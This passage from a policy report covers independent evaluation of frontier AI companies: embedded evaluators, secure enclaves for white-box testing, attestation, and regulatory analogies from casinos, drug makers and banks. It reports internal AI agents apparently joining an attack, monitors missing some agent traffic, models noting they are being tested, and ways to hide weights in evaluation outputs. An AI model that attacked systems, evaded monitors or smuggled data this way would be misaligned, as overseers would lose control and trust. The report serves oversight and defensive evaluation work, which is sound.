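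The evaluators had planned to spend two days on site. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search could easily miss agents that had only exchanged messages. After the evaluators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. On the third visit, the evaluators also learned that a recurring term in the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was an agent's name.

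The evaluators also tested whether the records were complete. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other evaluators could copy this check, but it is limited because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 5 million, a person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need about 37 years to read them all. The evaluators therefore left much of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that took time to notice. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used by about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the evaluators.

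Neither assessment included any reported work on model internals. Rein tested the systems around Anthropic's models. At OpenAI, the evaluators had extensive outside-the-box access and could read what the models had written, including their reasoning. But they did not have even black-box access to the main model in the attack. They could not send it prompts because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

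The two assessments are therefore good evidence that an AI company can host outsiders and learn from them, but no evidence about white-box testing. If OpenAI has kept the encrypted model, evaluators could still replay some of the July prompts on an isolated machine and read the activations. That might show whether the agents internally represented the attack as forbidden when they joined it.

### The chief executives' promises and the first pilots

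In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access". The team would have desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates his promise to 12 September.

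Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A week after the announcement, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found new weaknesses in it.

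OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the access as "scoped", but OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of that access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. The other two partners are METR and Goodfire. Goodfire specialises in interpreting models' internals, so its pilot seems the most likely to involve white-box work.

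NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and the choice of partners but agreed that they fall short of the promise. That seems right, since companies do not normally limit employees' access to one project for a few weeks. Even so, six people working for four months is about 500 working days, compared with 18 for the investigation in July and August.

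### Seven questions to settle before evaluators arrive

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists decisions that the evaluators and the AI company need to make and recommends an answer to each.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what those agents can do; the models' alignment | All of these, at a minimum |
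| How should they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | From all of these, with access equal to that of internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
| How long should they stay? | For a fixed period; until they complete agreed work; continuously | Continuously |
| When should an assessment take place? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | On a schedule and after serious incidents, if evaluators cannot stay continuously |
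| What terms should govern it? | Access rights, handling of information, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What should the public learn? | Nothing; that the assessment happened; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who should hear about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board; the government | A named senior employee, then the board; eventually the government, if they fail to act |

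They also recommend that evaluators receive any further information they ask for unless the developer has, and explains, a specific reason to refuse. The developer could redact sensitive details from a report but could not remove a finding because it was embarrassing. METR's first two assessments fell well short of this standard. Both were brief, and in the OpenAI assessment, the company could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work.

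Charnock and colleagues say evaluators may need white-box access to checkpoints to study alignment. They cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model wrote about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one part of training. A model may later stop writing such thoughts down but still have them. An evaluator with the checkpoints could train a probe on one where the thoughts are still visible and apply it to later ones. The probe might stop working as the model changed, so a falling score would not prove that the thoughts had gone.

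*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) similarly argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose long before any public release. As a first step, developers could run the evaluators' tests on their own checkpoints, which would cost little and need not delay a release.

### Borrowing from power stations, banks and patent lawsuits

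Regulators have long posted staff inside the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The OCC keeps examiners permanently at national banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Resident evaluators at an AI company would have time to learn its tools, which matters for white-box work because a probe or a fine-tuning run has to work with the developer's own software. They could also repeat the same test on each new checkpoint.

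Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators use only computers the developer manages, just as secure government facilities make visitors hand in their phones and other devices. The developer can then log what evaluators do and block copying. This also protects the model from weaknesses in the evaluator's security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a stolen key to a model's internals would be much more dangerous.

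"Employee-like" access is harder to define, because employees have very different permissions. Someone who assesses risks by reading reports may not be able to see any activations, while a senior alignment researcher may be able to train the model. A contract should therefore list the permitted operations and name the job whose access the evaluator will match. It should not let the evaluator copy the weights merely because a few employees can.

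Patent lawsuits provide a close precedent for analysis on the owner's computers. When one company accuses another of copying its software, the accused company's source code may be kept on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices. The other side's experts can read it there, but they are not allowed to take copies away, and someone logs every inspection. An AI evaluator needs to do more than read, so the developer would also have to supply computing power and a place to run the evaluator's code. The evaluators could work in a lockable room, as bank inspectors do, with email on a separate computer.

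Researchers who use confidential health records often work in a similar way, and staff check their results before release. The reports from Anthropic and OpenAI total 117 pages and would easily fit under a limit of 10 MB a day. The OpenAI transcripts average 5 million tokens each and would total about 26 GB, so exporting them at that rate would take seven years.

### The case for permanent supervision

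An assessment of an AI company goes out of date quickly because developers keep changing their models, the tools their agents can use and the systems that monitor them. Evaluators who stay at the company can check whether a repair still works a month later. They can also start work immediately after an incident because their contracts are already signed and their computers are already working. Charnock and colleagues conclude that continuous assessment is probably already justified.

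*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills, proposes giving the task to government officials. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Officials could read internal documents, attend meetings and question staff. They could start by spreading good practice between companies, and later delay a release or revoke a licence if they found a serious danger. Legislators would not have to write detailed technical rules before anyone knew which rules would work.

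Permanent supervision is expensive, and governments mostly reserve it for a small number of companies whose failure could do great harm. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, so the number of supervisors could stay manageable. Not all of them would need to work at the company. British bank supervisors, for example, mostly work from their own offices. Being on site matters more for white-box tests than for interviews or document reviews, because the material involved is more dangerous to send out.

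Wills acknowledges several drawbacks. Officials may defer too much to companies that could later hire them at much higher salaries. They may also use their discretion arbitrarily or extend supervision to less serious problems, and the secrets they collect would attract hackers.

The policy writer Leicht would rather send independent organisations into AI companies, with the government's backing, than send government officials. Leicht argues that these organisations have expertise the US government lacks, and that placing officials inside private companies would be too intrusive. The evaluators would report what they found, and the government would decide what to do about it. Leicht concedes that the government would still have to oversee the evaluators. It would therefore need some experts of its own, though fewer than if it did all the testing itself.

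### Unrelated secrets and the cost of hosting

An evaluator who comes to test a monitor may overhear two engineers discussing a new training method. Internal message channels mix safety reports with business plans and personal information, and staff may say things in conversation that they would not write in a formal reply.

Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work, limiting their permissions to what the assessment requires and logging their activity. Cooling-off periods before evaluators can join a competitor would also help. But every restriction on access makes it harder to find problems that nobody thought to look for, and finding them is one of the main reasons to work inside the company. A reasonable compromise is to start with narrow permissions that are easy to widen, so that evaluators see little unrelated work but can still follow a lead.

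Developers also worry about lawsuits. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could demand an evaluator's report in the same way. While assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing them. Agreed procedures for responding to court orders would reduce the risk, but only requiring assessments of all leading developers would remove the advantage of refusing.

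Hosting evaluators takes time from engineers, lawyers and security staff, and the evaluators need a lot of computing power. The OpenAI investigation used about $67,000 of credits a day. At that rate, a year of 250 working days would cost nearly $17 million. Routine work should be much cheaper, since few assessments involve so many long transcripts. But OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", so preventing even one such incident could save enough to fund a lot of evaluation.

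### Depending on the host

Evaluators who rely on a company's invitation have a reason not to offend it. METR said in its report on OpenAI that it depends on good relationships with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledged that these concerns had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

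METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI provided the computing credits, records and rooms. It also limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the models' private reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase other passages. METR marked the paraphrases and stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions. These disclosures at least let readers see where the company intervened, and Apollo's right to describe its own working conditions serves the same purpose.

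Leicht expects the problem to shrink if the government makes assessments mandatory, because evaluators would no longer need the company's goodwill to return. They could still adopt the company's assumptions after months in its office. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company periodically review the findings. For white-box tests, those colleagues could also write their own version of the analysis code and send it to the company to run on the same activations.

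### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the problem of how to get useful results once companies let evaluators in. An evaluator may have every permission they asked for and still run weak tests. The public may also mistake the evaluator's presence for approval.

Monitoring can cover nearly all of a company's agent traffic and still miss the small part in which agents are most likely to do harm. OpenAI had reported that its monitors missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, but one set of monitors did not run on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator with access to the system could ask for coverage figures for each type of task, starting with the most dangerous.

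Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test the developer's specific safety claims. Suppose a developer claims that its monitors catch 80% of harmful actions by agents. The evaluator could plant 100 such actions, chosen without the developer's help, and count how many the monitors flag. If the claim were true for actions of that kind, the monitors would flag 65 or fewer less than one time in a thousand. A result of 78 would be consistent with the claim, but it would not show how well the monitors would work against an agent that had studied them.

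Evaluators could test a claim about a model's internals in the same way. If a developer says that a probe detects deception, the evaluator should write new honest and deceptive scenarios, set the pass mark before seeing any scores and withhold the scenarios from the team that built the probe. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses expertise and repeatable tests alongside access. To make a white-box test repeatable, the developer would have to keep the probe and the evaluator's code as well as the model.

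## Running white-box tests in a sealed computing environment

Evaluators who work on a developer's computers usually have to show the developer their tests and trust its account of what the computers ran. A *secure enclave* can reduce both problems. It is a hardware-isolated computing environment meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading what runs in it. The developer puts in the weights, the evaluator puts in the tests, and neither can read the other's files.

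Evaluators have good reasons to hide their questions from developers. A developer who has seen them may train a model on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be too dangerous to share, or a government may have classified them.

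### How attestation works

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor, which derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the processor creates a separate key to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory, and destroys that key when the enclave stops. Large AI models also need graphics chips, and Nvidia's H100 was the first that could form part of an enclave.

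*Attestation* is a statement, signed by the hardware, of which software is running in an enclave. As the machine starts, each layer of software, from the firmware to the application, calculates a hash of the next layer before passing control to it. The chip signs these hashes. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that users can then get information about the software from the chip instead of from whoever operates it.

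Two additions make the statement harder to abuse. The evaluator sends a random number, and the chip includes it in what it signs, so the operator cannot pass off an old statement as a new one. The enclave also generates a new pair of encryption keys and includes the public key in the statement, so that the evaluator can encrypt data that only that enclave can read.

A hash is of little use unless someone knows which code produced it. If the enclave's software has a *reproducible build*, meaning that anyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same file, an evaluator can check by compiling the code, as gambling laboratories do. The evaluator can also rely on several other groups to rebuild the software, since a single honest group that publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

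A sealed environment still requires some trust, because the chip maker keeps the lowest layer of software secret and a flaw in any layer could expose everything inside. Recent physical attacks have made it too optimistic to argue, as Trask and colleagues do, that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat the protection.

### From agreed code to released results

Attestation identifies a program but cannot show that it is safe. An enclave would run a program that sent the weights to a stranger just as readily as one that tested them. Both sides therefore have to approve the code. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that uses PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined:

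1. The developer and the evaluator agree to run a test.
2. One of them sets up the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions, such as a fake model that accepts the same inputs as the real one.
5. Each side sends its code and its secret files to the enclave over an encrypted connection and chooses who may receive the results.
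6. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to the agreed recipient. It then shuts down.

The sixth step creates a problem because the code itself may be secret. The program that runs a model reveals how the developer designed the model, and an evaluator's grading program may reveal what the test checks for. PySyft therefore lets each side black out parts of its code, and a companion tool checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. For example, a hidden part may multiply two tables of numbers but may not open a network connection.

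This check does not stop a program from hiding data in the results. A grading program that should return a million probe scores could return a million pieces of the weights instead. The developer could catch this by inspecting the results, but in a test with secret questions, the results might reveal what the evaluator asked.

A small program inside the enclave, approved by both sides, could do the inspection instead. Suppose it outputs only the declared number of scores, each between 0 and 1 and rounded to two decimal places. Each score then has 101 possible values and can carry at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. A million scores could leak about 0.8 MB, less than a millionth of a 1 TB model, and the developer could set that limit without reading any of the scores.

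### Three sets of trials

| When | Model | Who took part | What they examined | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-2 (public) | Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined | Outputs only | 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the files, run the test and deliver the result |
| Published June 2026 | GLM-5.1 (public) | Pour Demain and Tinfoil | Activations | About a third longer per response than outside an enclave |
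| Announced August 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (secret) | Google and OpenMined, with AVERI and MLCommons, then with Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Outputs only | AVERI's part ran in July and August; no published running time |

In the 2024 trial, GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for one of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the UK institute's confidential questions, so neither side risked exposing a secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that each organisation stored its files on its own servers and sent them to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud only after both had approved the code. A researcher could write that code using mock files, without seeing the real ones.

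Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, note that Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the questions. They give the running time only as under two hours. The evaluator could also see the model's entire architecture, which did no harm with GPT-2 but would be unacceptable to most developers of secret models. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it together, but not whether either would trust the enclave with something valuable.

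*Attestable Audits* (2025) added a design for publishing signed results in a public register, where users could check them. Its prototype ran benchmarks in enclaves on Amazon's cloud. It too tested models' outputs rather than their internal workings.

The 2026 Gemini evaluation was the first in which both sides had something to protect. AVERI, the auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, used reserve questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these questions before, and they covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Singapore's institute then tested the same model with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

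AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI sent Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The public can therefore judge the method but not the model's safety. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts computing credits from Google DeepMind and other AI companies.

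The pilot also fell short of its design in ways that matter to an evaluator. AVERI could not inspect all the code, because rewriting the model to use only public software components would have taken too much engineering. The approved-list check did not cover all the code either. Outsiders could not reproduce builds of Google's enclave operating system, because each build requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation.

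Google owned the model, ran the cloud, supplied code that AVERI could not read and helped verify the result. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. It had better protection than a contract alone would have provided, but its secrecy still depended partly on Google's honesty. The weights stayed on Google's cloud throughout, so the pilot is weak evidence that an enclave can protect weights on someone else's machines.

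Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. This seems right, because those evaluators often cannot reveal their questions. But a test that examines only outputs is still a black-box test, even when it runs in the same computing environment as the weights.

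### Reading activations inside an enclave

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, and Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services, have gone further with a public model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, on eight graphics chips. Pour Demain used vllm-lens, a public tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. The tool attaches *hooks*, small pieces of code that copy a model's activations as each layer runs. Pour Demain also demonstrated software to control what an evaluator may do and take away.

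The hooks worked, but slowly. The main processor normally sends the graphics chip hundreds of instructions for every token. To save time, the software records the sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction. A replay skips the hooks, so the evaluator has to turn the recording off. In an enclave, the two processors also have to encrypt the data they exchange, which makes sending hundreds of separate instructions especially slow.

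McCann-Sayles and Verma separated the two effects with these timings:

| How the model ran | Outside an enclave | Inside an enclave | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| With recorded instructions | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11% |
| One instruction at a time, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33% |
| One instruction at a time, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38% |

For GLM-5.1, the enclave added about 7% to the running time with recorded instructions and 33% with hooks. Turning off the recording and adding hooks slowed the model more than the enclave did, making it take about 3.5 times as long even on an ordinary machine. Inside the enclave, a run with hooks took almost five times as long as normal use outside it. Developers could recover much of that time by turning off the recording only for the layers an evaluator wants to read, but McCann-Sayles and Verma leave this for future work.

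The experiment is good evidence that enclaves can support one important white-box technique on a large model. It did not test whether a developer would accept the risk with a proprietary model, since anyone can download GLM-5.1. Tinfoil also has a commercial interest in the result.

Pour Demain's wider plan would let evaluators steer the model, compute gradients for its inputs and study *expert routing*. Many large models contain groups of weights called experts and use only a few for each token. Studying which experts a model uses might show whether it handles dangerous requests differently. The tool can already steer models, but the published timings are only for reading activations.

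*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a more complete system, a "glass-box" architecture that would let evaluators study the model's internal computations without getting the weights. Its three main parts are an enclave to protect the model, a standard *instrumentation interface* to give evaluators signals from inside it, and an *egress pipeline* to control what leaves.

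An evaluator might ask the interface to apply a probe at layer 40 to 1,000 prompts and return one score per prompt. The interface would reject a request for all activations at all layers. The pipeline would then check the file of scores and count its size towards a total limit, since many small releases could add up to a large leak.

The design also includes three deployment layouts that differ in who has to trust whom, in the hope that more developers will accept at least one. Each layout requires a decision about who hosts the machines. A developer would probably feel safest hosting them itself, while an evaluator with secret test questions might prefer a neutral company.

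According to the proposal, the enclave technology is ready for use, but the instrumentation interface still has to be built and tested. The proposed next step is a small pilot facility. None of the published trials has let an outside evaluator examine the internals of a secret model, which would combine the two hardest requirements.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that exist. Some of the people who could close that gap now work together. Alejandro Tlaie Boria, who did the Pour Demain research, has led AI audits at OpenMined since September 2026.

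### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat some enclaves. In one type of attack, researchers put a cheap device between the processor and its memory, then observed or altered the encrypted data passing between them. Some researchers also recovered the secret keys used to sign attestations. Chip makers generally do not promise that their enclaves will withstand this kind of attack.

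A stolen signing key is particularly dangerous because a thief could use it to make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave. A developer that relied on attestation alone might then send its weights to the thief. To reduce this risk, the developer should send its weights only to specific machines in a building it trusts, with guards and cameras, and treat attestation as an additional check.

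Who bears the remaining risk depends on who hosts the enclave. If the developer hosts it, a physical attack by the developer's staff would expose only the evaluator's questions, since the developer already has the weights. If the evaluator or a cloud company hosts it, the same attack could expose the weights. Hosting with the developer is therefore safer for most white-box tests, because leaked questions cost far less to replace than a leaked model.

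Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also contain a model that tried to alter its own weights or test environment, because the hashes would no longer match and the machine would stop. But the attestation they describe measures software only as it loads, so the machine would have to keep measuring while the model ran to catch a later change.

Developers may adopt enclaves for their own protection, even if evaluators don't ask for them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes how an AI company could use enclaves to protect customers' conversations, its weights or both while serving a model. An evaluator could then ask to use the existing system, which would be much easier than persuading the developer to build one.

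### Speed, large models and fine-tuning

Both OpenMined trials cite a slowdown of less than 5%, a figure taken from Nvidia's earlier measurements of the H100. Other tests give a wider range. *OpenPcc* (2026) ran a small public model on an H100 and found that its privacy software added a single-digit percentage to the graphics chip's working time, on top of the overhead from the enclave hardware.

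Phala, another company that sells enclave services, found that the newer B300 chip lost 13% to 22% of its speed on ordinary language models and up to 25% on mixture-of-experts models. The loss may grow as chips improve, because their calculations are speeding up more than the encrypted connection is. With the same software, the loss was about 10% on a slower chip and 26% on the B300.

Evaluators can probably tolerate this slowdown. If a chip loses a quarter of its speed, a ten-hour test takes a little over 13 hours. The same loss would matter far more to a company serving millions of customers.

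Model size is a harder problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory, but a 1 TB model would need at least 13 H100s spread across several machines. Each machine would have to attest its software and encrypt its traffic with the others. Even with encryption, an observer may learn about the model's design from when its chips communicate. Trask and colleagues list evaluation on many machines as their next milestone.

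Fine-tuning is possible but needs even more memory. Tinfoil (2026) mentions a year of measurements with partners that included further training of Kimi K2-Thinking, a large public model, with enclave protection on. None of the evaluation trials included fine-tuning.

One advantage of an enclave is that it could dispose of a model that an evaluator has fine-tuned to stop refusing dangerous requests. If the approved code never saves that model outside the enclave, the model becomes unreadable when the enclave shuts down and destroys its encryption keys. The evaluator should keep the training examples and settings so that someone can repeat the experiment without anyone having to store the dangerous model.

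### Contracts and code review

Computing took only 4% of the 28 minutes in the 2024 trial. People spent the rest writing and approving the test, although they were all on the same call and used public material. Tests on real secrets also involve lawyers and security staff. Trask and colleagues now regard legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

White-box research would make delays worse, because both sides would have to approve every change to the evaluator's code. If an evaluator made ten changes a day and each took 27 minutes to approve, approvals would take four and a half hours a day.

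Drawing on the glass-box design, the two sides could approve the instrumentation interface once and then let the evaluator vary the prompts, probe directions and layer numbers without further review. They would still need to limit the total number of requests, but reviewers could spend their time on the few experiments that need new code.

Beers and Toner expect the necessary scaling to take significant engineering, but they think the basic research problems have been solved. Their view is more convincing for output tests than for white-box tests. An enclave can enforce only what a developer has agreed to, and Beers and Toner point out that in the deployments so far, the model's owner could veto any question.

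### When a remote interface is enough

A developer can avoid most of this trouble by running a *remote interface*. The evaluator sends prompts or commands over the internet, and the developer's ordinary servers carry them out and return the results. Such an interface could offer probes, steering, gradients and fine-tuning as well as questions and answers. An enclave changes whom the two sides have to trust, without adding new ways to study a model.

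| | Remote interface | Enclave hosted by the developer | Enclave hosted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer see the tests? | Yes | No, if the evaluator can check all the code and nobody attacks the hardware | No, if the evaluator can check all the code |
| Where are the weights? | With the developer | With the developer | On another organisation's machines |
| How does the evaluator know what ran? | From the developer | From the attestation | From the attestation |
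| What does it take to start? | A contract and a login | A contract, code review and special hardware | The same, plus the developer's trust in the host |

The remote interface is usually the better choice for an evaluator whose tests are public or who can write new ones each time, because it is faster to set up and allows quick changes to an experiment. Charnock and colleagues link their highest level of access, AL3, to privacy-preserving tools, but a developer can offer activations to a trusted evaluator before an enclave system is finished.

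Remote interfaces and enclaves also work well together. Suppose an evaluator has prepared 2,000 deceptive answers to test a deception probe. The evaluator could develop the probe through a remote interface, using 1,500 answers that the developer may see, and then run the finished probe in an enclave on the other 500. Both sides would have to approve the code only once. If the probe caught about 80% of the hidden answers, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. A much higher score on the 1,500 visible answers would suggest that someone had fitted the probe or the model to questions they already knew.

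## Checking that the system examined is the system in use

An enclave can show an evaluator which model it ran during a test, but the developer's customers may be using a different one. The developer might have prepared a safer version for the test, or updated the product a week later. Either way, an accurate report on the tested model might not apply to the model in use.

Gambling regulators compare files to check that the system in use is the one that was examined. Drug factories and bank models keep changing, so their regulators also have rules about which changes a company must report and which need permission.

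### Comparing hashes on the casino floor

When a laboratory certifies a slot machine's program, it records the program's hash. A toy hash, for example, might join a game's three prizes, 850, 20 and 8, into the number 850208, divide it by 97 and keep the remainder, which is 3. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same answer. If someone raises the top prize to 851, the remainder becomes 33, so an inspector comparing the two remainders can tell that the prizes have changed.

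A cheat could defeat this simple check by adding 97, since 850305 also leaves a remainder of 3. Cryptographic hashes are designed to make such tricks impractical. Toms (2023) explains in *GAT*, a guide for regulators from the testing company GLI, that the SHA-1 method turns a file of any length into 40 characters. That allows about 10⁴⁸ different results, so an altered file is extremely unlikely to match the original's result by accident.

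The check has four steps:

1. The laboratory records the hash of the certified program.
2. When the program reaches the casino, an inspector hashes the storage device and compares the result with the laboratory's before anyone installs it.
3. Later, an inspector connects a laptop to the machine and instructs it to hash its own program.
4. The inspector compares the new hash with the laboratory's and checks that the regulator still approves that version.

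The Missouri Code of State Regulations' *Electronic Gaming Device Authentication* requires machines to finish the third step within 20 minutes, without restarting. The inspector uses a port inside the cabinet and does not have to open the locked compartment that holds the circuit boards. While one machine is calculating, the inspector can start the check on the next.

Nevada also requires automatic checks. Under the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026), a machine must check its programs whenever it starts up, it resets or someone opens its door, and must become unplayable if the check fails. Where a central server runs the games, the server must check its own programs at least every 24 hours. The server's log must record who changed a program, when and why. The standard still specifies SHA-1 for checks on demand, despite that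 algorithm's known weakness.

A mismatch shows that the program differs from the certified one, but not why. The cause could be cheating, a damaged storage device or an unrecorded update. Stopping the program before investigating is still sensible, and AGCO's *Part E*, the Ontario regulator's rules on verifying software, requires a program that fails the check to stop safely and notify the operator. A program that passes may still have a fault that the laboratory missed when it certified the program.

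Some regulators worry that a hacker could program a machine to return the right hash while running different software. Toms replies that inspectors checked the hashing software before installation, but this is reassuring only if nobody has replaced it since, which is what the inspector is trying to find out. The older method avoids this problem because the inspector removes the storage device and hashes it on separate equipment. However, this puts the machine out of service and may damage the device. Toms recommends keeping both methods, and a regulator could use the older, slower one on a few machines chosen at random.

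### Which changes need permission

A drug company may change its equipment, suppliers or methods many times after the FDA approves a drug. The FDA regulation *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (21 CFR 314.70) sorts these changes by how much they could harm the drug's quality, safety or effectiveness.

| Potential for harm | Example | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | A new formula or sterilisation method | Get the FDA's approval before selling the changed drug |
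| Moderate | A new container that does not affect the drug's quality | Notify the FDA at least 30 days before selling it |
| Minimal | A replacement machine of the same design | Describe the change in the next annual report |

The company must assess the effects of every manufacturing change before it sells drugs made with that change. During the 30-day period, the FDA can decide that a change needs approval after all. Some improvements can take effect as soon as the FDA receives the notice, such as an extra quality test or a stronger warning on the label.

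A company can also ask the FDA to approve a *protocol*, which sets out in advance the tests that a type of change must pass. Those changes may then need less scrutiny. But the tests can detect only the dangers that somebody thought to look for, and nobody was testing valsartan for NDMA when its supplier changed the manufacturing process.

The EU rules for banks' credit models rely more on numerical thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) requires a bank to get permission for certain listed changes, and for any change that cuts risk-weighted assets by at least 1.5% across the whole banking group or at least 15% for the loans that the model covers. The bank must give two months' notice of a cut of at least 5% on those loans. Increases do not count towards these thresholds, because the danger is that the bank will hold too little capital.

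In the earlier mortgage example, a lower estimate of defaults cut the bank's capital requirement from €20 million to €12.5 million. Three successive cuts of 14.5% would have the same effect, though none would reach 15%. The regulation therefore forbids banks from splitting a material change into smaller ones, and requires them to choose the stricter category when in doubt. Banks applying for permission must also provide the version numbers of the current and previous models.

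The EBA's *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026) found that banks' requests for permission under these rules had delayed improvements to models and left supervisors less time to investigate problems they had spotted themselves. The EBA's draft, which needs the Commission's endorsement, would always require permission for fundamental changes to the definition of default, the design of the model (such as replacing a simple formula with a neural network) and the method of measuring risk. Many other changes would need permission only if they crossed the numerical thresholds.

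The draft also clarifies that a bank changes an approved model when it recalibrates the model on new data, but not when it runs the model on its latest customer data. The same distinction works for AI models, which change when they are trained on new prompts but not when they answer them.

Regulators can require permission for changes without imposing a long wait. Under the faster process that the ECB announced for use from October 2026, a bank can start using a changed credit model before an on-site inspection, although the ECB can still make the bank wait in sensitive cases.

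### Huawei's source code in Banbury

British officials faced a harder version of the matching problem with telephone networks. At the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examiners study the Chinese company's network equipment and its source code. Huawei owns the centre, while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre directs its work. A separate board oversees the centre and reports to the government's national security adviser, for example in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019).

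The examiners needed to show *binary equivalence*, meaning that the program installed in British networks matched what the source code in Banbury would produce. They could not just compile the code and compare hashes, because compiling the same code twice can give different files if the compiler's version or settings differ, or if the compiler writes the date into the file. A mismatch might therefore be harmless, but a backdoor could also cause one.

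In 2018, the board said it wanted the centre to be able "to routinely show equivalence" between the installed programs and the code the centre held, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. The board also reported that Huawei did not sufficiently control some security-critical software from other companies.

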